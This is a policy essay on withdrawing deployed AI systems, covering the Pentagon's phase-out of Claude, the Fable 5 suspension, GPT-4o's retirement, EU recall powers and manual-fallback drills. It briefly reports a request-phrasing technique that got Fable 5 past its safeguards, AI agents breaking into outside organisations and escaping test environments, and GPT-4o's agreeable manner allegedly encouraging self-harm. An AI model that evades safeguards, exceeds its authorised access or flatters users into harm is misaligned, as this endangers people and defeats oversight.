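An organisation that has used AI to reduce its staff may have too few people left to do the work without it. In *Load-Bearing*, a study of American critical infrastructure such as electricity and water, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a day with AI and has kept 20 caseworkers, each able to assess ten a day by hand. If no AI model were working, they could decide only 200 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 800 a day even if they were as skilled as ever.

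## What happened when deployed AI systems were withdrawn

On 27 February 2026 the US Department of Defense set a six-month deadline for ending its use of Claude, an Anthropic AI model that many of its staff relied on. On 5 October, a little over seven months later, it announced that it had stopped. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also withdrew models from the public at short notice, and the British government replaced a data system built by Palantir.

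### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

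*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites officials who said that in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. Other companies sold comparable models, but the Pentagon had to approve them before using them for that work.

Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Removing Claude from Maven therefore required work by Palantir as well as the Pentagon.

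### Two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

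Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would treat Claude as a danger by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

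Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. That made the final deadline 2 September, a few days after Hegseth's original one.

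Hegseth and Trump both expected Claude to be easy to replace. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and Trump wrote of Claude, "We don't need it". Yet the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, since the Pentagon was still using a product it described as an urgent risk. The requirement is easier to understand if the Pentagon could not have stopped using Claude at once without disrupting its own work.

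### The case for each side

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations its software can support. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for technology, said in a television interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He considered this a supply chain risk because the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, who could not use the tool for their work. According to the court record, only two restrictions remained in dispute by the end of the negotiations, and these were much narrower than the limits Michael described.

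Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that if a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be certain that the software will be available when they need it. This argument does not depend on how many restrictions there were. The concern about dependence is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by choosing another supplier.

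Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another company's model. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Anthropic sued over the penalties, which went well beyond the loss of a contract.

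Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract immediately after the ban, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

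National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

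Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority's reading could apply far beyond this dispute, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

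On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

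### Why the phase-out took seven months

Some of the delay was technical. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon also had to choose the replacements, and it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, three months into the phase-out, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

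A replacement begun in March 2026 would have been ready between March and September 2027 by Saunders's estimate, but the Pentagon says it finished in October 2026. It may have sped up its reviews, or approving a new model inside an existing platform may take less time than approving a whole new system. Removing a model can also be much quicker than replacing everything it did, and some tasks went back to people instead of to another model. One official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had previously done.

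Accounts conflict on when Maven work moved off Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to move the rest by the end of the month. But people familiar with the department told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. They said much of its use had been through Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, thought Claude's place in Maven explained why removal had taken so long.

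If Michael is right, the Pentagon completed its best-known technical task well before the deadline, and something else caused the overrun. But rebuilding Maven may have been the main obstacle if the BBC's sources are right about it. Neither account lists the systems involved and when they changed.

Reluctance to replace Claude also slowed the work. Several users and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives. Some staff delayed replacing it because they were still using it to build new workflows, and developers did not want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

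Waiting can make sense for one team but make the whole organisation late. Suppose 20 teams must replace a model within 26 weeks, and each needs a week with the same certification office. If they go one after another from the start, the last finishes in week 20. A single team could wait until week 25 and still be on time. But if all 20 wait until the end of week 16 to see whether the dispute is settled, the last will finish in week 36, ten weeks late. The delay would look technical because the teams would be queuing for certification, but their reluctance would have caused it.

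The war with Iran made it harder to change tools. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and the military was using Claude to analyse intelligence. Staff who kept using a familiar tool in wartime may have been protecting operations rather than resisting an order. The available reports do not show how much each motive contributed.

The courts probably caused little delay directly. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the Pentagon could continue the removal throughout. Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic in March and August concerned the other designation and the wider federal ban. The lawsuits may have caused more delay through people's expectations, because a team that replaced Claude risked doing the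 work for nothing as long as Anthropic might win or settle.

Seventeen former national security officials suggested another reason for the difficulty while making a legal argument. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they said the Pentagon should have assessed the threat, the likely consequences and the alternatives before it decided. Such a review would also have shown which systems depended on Claude. Instead, the Pentagon announced the ban and then asked its contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic.

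Contractors can't easily tell whether they rely on Claude, because it may be inside another company's product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for direct and indirect uses before certifying that they have none.

### What replaced Claude

Maven's users received newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In the spring, one contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts are opinions from people with a stake in the change, and the models improved in the months between the two statements. A fair comparison would require testing the old and new systems on the same intelligence tasks and counting the errors.

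An official who uses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. Only part of that difference comes from the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not connect to an email inbox and did not let staff build agents, and those limits would make Claude less useful too.

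Michael thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic. Using several should make it easier to remove another in the future, provided that staff have tested and approved the others for the same work. Using several models does not reduce the department's dependence on language models in general, which probably grew as more of its staff started using them.

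It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon stopped using Claude completely. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson who said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the department was using Claude at all, he said only that it was not using it for war activities, the supply chain or "those things that they refuse to do". The government had also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding software vulnerabilities. The Pentagon may therefore have removed Claude from military operations while keeping some access to Anthropic's technology.

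### Palantir's British contracts

Palantir's British contracts concern data platforms, not AI models. A data platform brings together records from different organisations so that staff can search, combine and update them. As with Maven, a platform can be hard to leave partly because people build their daily procedures in the supplier's software.

The Homes for Ukraine scheme housed refugees with British hosts. Councils used Palantir's system to get details of the arrivals and of the hosts they had to check. The National Audit Office reported that about 131,000 people had come to Britain under the scheme by late August 2023. After the free period described earlier, the housing department paid for the system for about three years, then replaced it with its own.

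The replacement shows that a free offer need not lead to permanent dependence. The scheme had one responsible department, a fairly narrow purpose and fewer new arrivals over time. The department also had employees who could build and run a substitute. But it had to keep paying Palantir until the substitute was ready, because councils could not stop checking hosts.

NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) in England, also began with a nominal price. In March 2020 it paid Palantir £1 for initial work on a store of Covid-19 data. A two-year contract worth about £23.5 million followed that December. In June 2023 NHS England gave Palantir a further contract, worth about £25 million, to keep its existing tools running and move them to a new platform, for which it had not yet chosen a supplier.

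In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to supply the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which connects information that hospitals hold separately, such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and the number of free beds. Other companies could bid, so the contract was not simply an extension of Palantir's earlier £1 deal with the NHS. But Palantir had an advantage, because NHS staff already used its software and would have had to move their work to a new system if another company had won. Nobody can tell from the result alone how much that advantage mattered.

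NHS England can use a break clause to end the contract in early 2027, but it would still need a replacement. If it began building one in November 2026 and took three years, the length of time the housing department paid for its Palantir system, it would finish in late 2029. That is nearly three years after the break date and only about a year before the contract's maximum term ends.

The comparison is rough because the housing department probably spent only part of those three years on its replacement, and the NHS platform serves many more organisations and would be harder to reproduce. Whether NHS England built a replacement or bought another company's platform, it would need to prepare long before the clause takes effect, or pay Palantir to continue during the change. The clause also gives NHS England less power to bargain over the price if Palantir knows that the NHS has no replacement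 ready.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, which barred Anthropic from offering them to foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States.

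Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Americans lost access too. The order applied only to some users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they used the models. It therefore suspended both models for everyone worldwide.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models and said that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

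If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, because attackers could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. But the government could not know the test results on 12 June, and a temporary suspension gave both sides time to examine the report. The argument for suspending a system before investigating is strongest when access is easy to restore and users have an alternative.

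Most users still had other models available when Claude Fable 5 was suspended. *Claude Fable 5 Suspended*, a guide for users during the outage, explained that Anthropic's other models still worked. Ten days into the suspension, Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) advised businesses to plan for continued unavailability instead of an imminent return. This advice suggests how users could cope, but it does not show how many switched models or what the change cost them.

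The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored public access on its own services the next day and said it would restore access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives the figure as 19 days, counting to the day access returned.

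Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their ordinary plans only until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that this period was shorter than the one originally offered.

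The Fable 5 suspension is weak evidence about lock-in. The model had been publicly available for only three days, so few organisations could have built much around it. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be a harder test. It would be harder still if it covered all of a developer's models, since the users of Fable 5 could fall back on older ones from the same company.

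### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI voluntarily removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 and took away the menu of older models. Conversations begun with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on most standard tests, but many users found it colder and protested on Reddit and X with the slogan "keep4o".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said within about a day that paying users would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and they could do so within a week. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 to make it warmer. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so the company only had to put it back on the menu of models. Reversing the decision would have been much slower if OpenAI had already reassigned the computers needed to run it.

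On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

That figure may understate the loss. Among 500 million people, 0.1% would still be 500,000. The percentage also could not include free users who wanted GPT-4o, because they had not been able to choose it since August. Like the average hours of use discussed earlier, it does not measure how much the model's users would miss it.

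Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts from the August protest. Some people had built the model into their work and did not want to rebuild their routines. Others said they felt emotionally attached to it, as they would to a friend or companion. Lai argued that people became angrier because OpenAI had given them no choice, and that this turned individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights.

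The posts came from people who had joined the protest, so they show why some users objected but not how common those feelings were. Many ChatGPT users may not have noticed the change. The evidence is still useful because the two groups would need different help. A firm that relies on particular answers can test a new model before the old one disappears, but someone who misses a companion may gain little from a technically better replacement.

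The protest also made it harder to withdraw a model that some people considered dangerous. By November 2025 families were suing OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to harm themselves. Its critics and defenders often described the same agreeable manner, which made people want to keep talking to it. A developer that waits until users stop objecting may therefore leave a harmful model available longest to the people most attached to it.

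### Comparing the exits

The withdrawals differed in how much warning users had and in what they could use afterwards.

| System | Who ordered the withdrawal | Notice | Time until use ended | Substitute | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | The president and the Defense Secretary | Six months | Just over seven months, by the Pentagon's account | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google | Workflows and agents built with Claude, and time spent replacing them |
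| Palantir's Homes for Ukraine system | The housing department | Set by the department itself | About three years after it began paying | A system of its own | The work put into the old system |
| Fable 5 | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | None | The same day | Older Claude models or other companies' models | The newest model for 18 days |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | The same day | GPT-5 | A familiar model, for several days |
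| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | 15 days | Newer versions of GPT-5 | A familiar model, permanently |

Exit times do not always show how much users depended on a system. Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 in a day because it controlled the service, and OpenAI could do the same with GPT-4o. Users could not delay either withdrawal. But Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivery, and the Pentagon decided when each of its systems would stop using it. If Anthropic had been able to switch off Claude Gov on 27 February, its use would have ended that day, but the Pentagon would have been no better prepared to manage without it.

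A more useful measure would be the time from the order until users could do the same work to the same standard. For most users of Fable 5 this may have been minutes, because they could return to the model they had used the week before. For the Pentagon it could be longer than seven months, if some staff still search by hand for information they used to find with Claude. Someone attached to GPT-4o as a companion may have no equivalent to switch to.

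Technical work, reluctance and the law also caused different amounts of delay in each case. The government mainly determined how long the Fable 5 suspension lasted, since Anthropic restored its own services within a day of receiving permission, although it had used the wait to train the new classifier. GPT-4o's retirement faced almost no technical or legal obstacles, and users' objections alone postponed it by six months. At the Pentagon, technical work and reluctance overlapped, and the courts left the removal order in force.

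These causes call for different remedies. More engineers or faster certification would have helped Palantir rebuild Maven, but would not have persuaded an agency to start work while it expected a settlement. A final court ruling could have ended that uncertainty without making any system easier to rebuild. Extra notice would have helped businesses that used GPT-4o to test its successor, but would only have delayed the loss for people who wanted the old model.

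## Rules and designs that keep deployed AI open to revision

The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude before it had a list of the systems that contained the model. Lawmakers can prepare for such cases by deciding who may withdraw a model and what its users must have ready. Engineers can build systems that are easier to switch away from.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider meet its legal obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

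The AI Office can request that a provider reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The article sets no such condition for a recall, a more drastic measure, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This vaguer standard lets the Commission act quickly in an emergency, but providers cannot easily predict what would justify a recall.

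The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If the company expected to earn €1 billion from the model in Europe, a single fine might not persuade it to comply.

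A recall would probably come after several milder steps. The Commission can first ask for documents, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. According to the Service Desk's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and the experts may ask for access to the source code. The AI Office may also negotiate with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding instead of removing the model.

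The power to test models matters because the Commission previously depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

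The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the questions followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

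In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But in late November it was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

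Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identifies the difficulty as models that escape from a test environment. Recalling such a model would do little if the developer had not yet released it, because no customers would have it.

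### What a recall can reach

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system, meaning a finished product, as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. The Act does not separately define recall for the models inside these products, and what recalling a model could achieve depends on who holds its parameters.

| How people use the model | What the developer can do | What may continue |
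|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | Switch it off in the EU or everywhere | Use of the text and software it has already produced |
| Inside another company's product | Stop answering the product's requests | The product, if its maker can substitute another model |
| From downloaded parameters | Delete the official files and warn users | Every copy on other people's computers |

am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that when a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, new conversations switched to another Claude model, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also failed until developers chose a different model.

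An EU order would be easier to apply to one region than the American order was, because a company can estimate a user's location more easily than their nationality. Some users could still disguise their location.

A product built on a recalled model may have faults of its own. A benefits office's fraud tool could use a sound model and still delay payments on very weak evidence. National authorities, not the AI Office, generally supervise such products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which would probably include this tool, until 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

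This division also affects who can complain. A claimant can use the AI Office's complaints tool to report certain AI products, but not a model provider's breach of its duties. The software company that built the fraud tool can report such a breach through a different channel. It may hesitate if its business depends on that provider, although its employees may be able to report anonymously as whistleblowers.

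If people have already downloaded a model's parameters, the Commission could ask the developer and the sites that host the files to remove them. It would then have to find the people still using copies. Large companies would probably stop if continued use were illegal, but a recall would do least to stop people who intended to misuse the model.

### Duties to prepare an exit

A customer that has to leave a supplier needs its data, time to move and an alternative. European and American rules require some preparation for such a move.

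| Rule | Who it applies to | What triggers it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Cloud companies and their customers | A customer gives notice that it wants to switch | The cloud company helps to move the customer's data and applications |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A firm uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function | The firm keeps a documented and tested exit plan |
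| US memorandum M-25-22 | Most federal agencies | An agency signs or extends a contract for AI | The contract includes protection against dependence on the supplier |

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. As adopted, it lets a cloud provider require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days. A provider that shows 30 days is technically unfeasible can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch, but the Act does not rule out penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

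These rights cover the customer's own data and not the supplier's model, so free data transfer removes only part of the switching cost.

DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, goes further by requiring a firm to plan its exit before it wants to leave. The plan must cover events such as supplier failure or worsening service, and the firm must review it periodically. However, plans that would work for each firm alone can fail if many firms use them at the same time. Suppose ten banks each plan to move to the same rival cloud, and each needs 10 units of computing capacity. If the rival has 30 units to spare, every bank could pass its own test, but only three could move at once. A supervisor could find this problem by comparing the plans, which a single bank could not do.

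In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. Where applicable, contracts must include terms that keep the cost of switching suppliers from becoming prohibitive, such as the right to move data and models, training from the supplier, and rights to software written under the contract. The memorandum also favours suppliers that do not require minimum spending.

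An agency that runs its own tests must choose the data itself, and the supplier should not have access to it. This makes the tests harder to manipulate. The agency could also use the same data to compare a possible replacement with the current system, which would save work if it had to leave the supplier quickly.

M-25-22 covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older contracts if agencies later extend them. The first one-dollar OneGov deals came in August, so M-25-22 may not have applied to them. It exempts intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and common products that include some AI, such as word processors. The Pentagon's most sensitive uses of Claude would probably have been exempt.

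Much of the memorandum is advice that agencies should follow "where practicable", and it does not require them to rehearse leaving a supplier. Later guidance may also limit what they can take when they leave. Executive Gov reports that the budget office told agencies to avoid requiring suppliers of language models to disclose the models' parameters. This protects trade secrets, but an agency without the parameters cannot run the model elsewhere.

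### Building systems that are easier to change

A developer or customer can release a new system in stages, starting with a small share of users. They expand the release only if the system meets a standard set in advance, and otherwise return to the previous version. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day, and a new model wrongly refuses 2% of them. If appeals take 30 days to reveal the fault, a full release would produce 600 wrong refusals in that time, compared with 30 if the model were released to 5% of claimants.

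Staged release helps less when the office needs a certain number of mistakes to recognise the fault. If it notices after 20 wrong refusals, it finds the problem in one day with a full release and in 20 days with the smaller release, but both harm 20 people. In that case, better checks would help more than a slower release.

Operators can return to an earlier version only if it still exists. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version when a new one performs badly, and asks agencies to make sure the parts they need remain available. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later return possible but does not guarantee access. Someone would still have to provide computers, compatible software and the old prompts, and protect the stored parameters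 from theft. The developer may also have retired the model because it was unsafe.

Engineers can make models easier to replace by putting a common interface between them and the rest of an organisation's software. As with GREASE, regularly exercising this flexibility can reveal faults before it is needed. For example, an insurer could send 5% of its real claims to a second model each day and compare the results. However, a common interface may leave out useful features that only one supplier offers, so some customers will prefer to connect more closely to that supplier's model.

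A regulator can also keep alternatives available by protecting access to a platform. Meta excluded rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in January 2026 and later offered to readmit them for a fee, which the European Commission considered too high for them to pay. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates. Meta had allowed free access before, so it did not need to build anything new.

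The WhatsApp order ends when the investigation does, or in June 2029 at the latest. A government could similarly set an expiry date for an agency's permission to use an AI system. The system would then stop unless officials renewed the permission, rather than continuing by default as it would after an ordinary review. The people who want to keep it would have to make the case for renewal.

American agencies have weaker versions of this rule, neither of which stops a system automatically. M-25-22 recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. According to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight*, many agencies' chief information officers must advise whether to continue, change or end technology programmes, with monthly reports from May 2026.

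An expiry date on permission to use an AI system has little force if no substitute is ready by then, because officials must either renew the permission or interrupt the service. They should decide whether to renew early enough to leave time to replace the system. If replacement takes 18 months and permission ends in December 2029, they need to decide by June 2028.

### Testing the manual fallback

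Organisations that plan to return to manual work need people who can do it. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many American states still used in their unemployment benefit systems. Few young programmers had learned it, so when 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement.

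RAND proposes a reserve of workers for essential services, with paid training places, written procedures, regular recertification and drills. Governments or employers would call on it if AI systems were hacked, shut down or less reliable than expected. Team8's *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), a report from an investment firm, argues that hospitals have largely assumed they can go back to manual work, an assumption that is becoming less true. It contrasts them with Netflix, which deliberately disables some of its own servers to check that its service keeps running.

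A hospital could run an eight-hour exit drill to test whether it can manage without an AI system. Suppose the system ranks scans by urgency and drafts reports for doctors to check, which lets the hospital report 30 scans an hour, as fast as they arrive. Before the drill, the hospital decides that at most 60 of the day's 240 reports may be late and that every urgent scan needs a report within an hour. It then hides the system from the doctors.

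| Hour of the drill | What happens | Reports per hour | Reports delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff set up a manual list | 10 | 20 |
| 2–3 | The doctors on duty work without AI | 18 | 24 |
| 4–8 | Reserve doctors join them | 24 | 30 |

The hospital fails its test because 74 reports, or 31%, are late. If staff had a manual list ready, they might complete 20 reports in the first hour. If the reserve doctors also arrived an hour earlier, the number of late reports would fall to 58, just within the limit.

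The drill must not endanger patients. The AI system could keep running in another room, where a doctor would watch its warnings and end the drill if colleagues overlooked an urgent scan. This would also show how many urgent cases people miss without the system, which the number of late reports does not measure.

The disruption continues after the system returns. If the hospital could report 35 scans an hour while 30 arrived, it would need about 15 hours to clear the 74 late reports. It should also check the system before relying on it again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* distinguishes restoring a service from restoring confidence in its decisions. The hospital might run the system on 200 old scans with known diagnoses and compare its answers with the answers it gave before the drill.

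Passing an eight-hour drill would not prove that the hospital could manage without AI for months. Even with the reserve doctors, the hospital falls six scans further behind every hour. It would need twice as many reserve doctors to keep up, and they might have other jobs to return to. To stop using the AI permanently, the hospital would have to hire people, buy another system or do fewer scans.

### Objections to making revision easy

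Spare staff and systems cost money that an organisation could spend on its normal work. RAND accepts that a reserve is inefficient until someone needs it, and compares it to a backup generator. If the hospital's reserve costs €300,000 a year and would prevent €5 million of harm in a serious failure, it is worth having when the chance of such a failure is above 6% a year. But if the hospital bears only €1 million of that harm and patients bear the rest, the hospital would pay for the reserve itself only if the chance were above 30%. This is a reason for governments to require or fund some reserves.

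Pendleton and colleagues think investment in AI is now large enough to pay for making critical infrastructure more resilient, and that the same changes could later become prohibitively expensive. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting their systems to in the 1990s, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports acting early but does not show how much to spend. Nobody has good estimates of how often a hospital or water company will lose its AI systems.

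Money also doesn't solve the problem of keeping people skilled at work they rarely do. RAND notes that people may not spend years training for an occupation they expect AI to take over. A paid reserve might attract some of them, but a few drills a year may not preserve the judgement that comes from daily practice. The colonoscopy studies are too short to show how quickly such skills fade.

Backups may also share a model or cloud with the system they are meant to replace, and so fail with it. Organisations can trace these connections and choose a more independent backup, which will often mean doing the work by hand. This can be difficult in critical infrastructure, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply them increasingly use AI. If a grid operator needed a remote AI system to restore power, and the data centre needed that power to run, neither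 could restart without the other. The operator can avoid this by keeping a local way to restore power that needs neither the AI system nor the grid, but tracing every such loop across a country would be much harder.

A sudden recall can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. The Commission could reduce this danger by restricting only the risky uses, or by giving users time to move. Suppose a model causes 2 units of harm for each day it stays in use. Stopping it at once would cause its users 30 units of harm, and each day of notice would reduce this by 5. Six days' notice would be best, with a total harm of 12 units. If the model caused 10 units of harm a day, stopping it immediately would be better.

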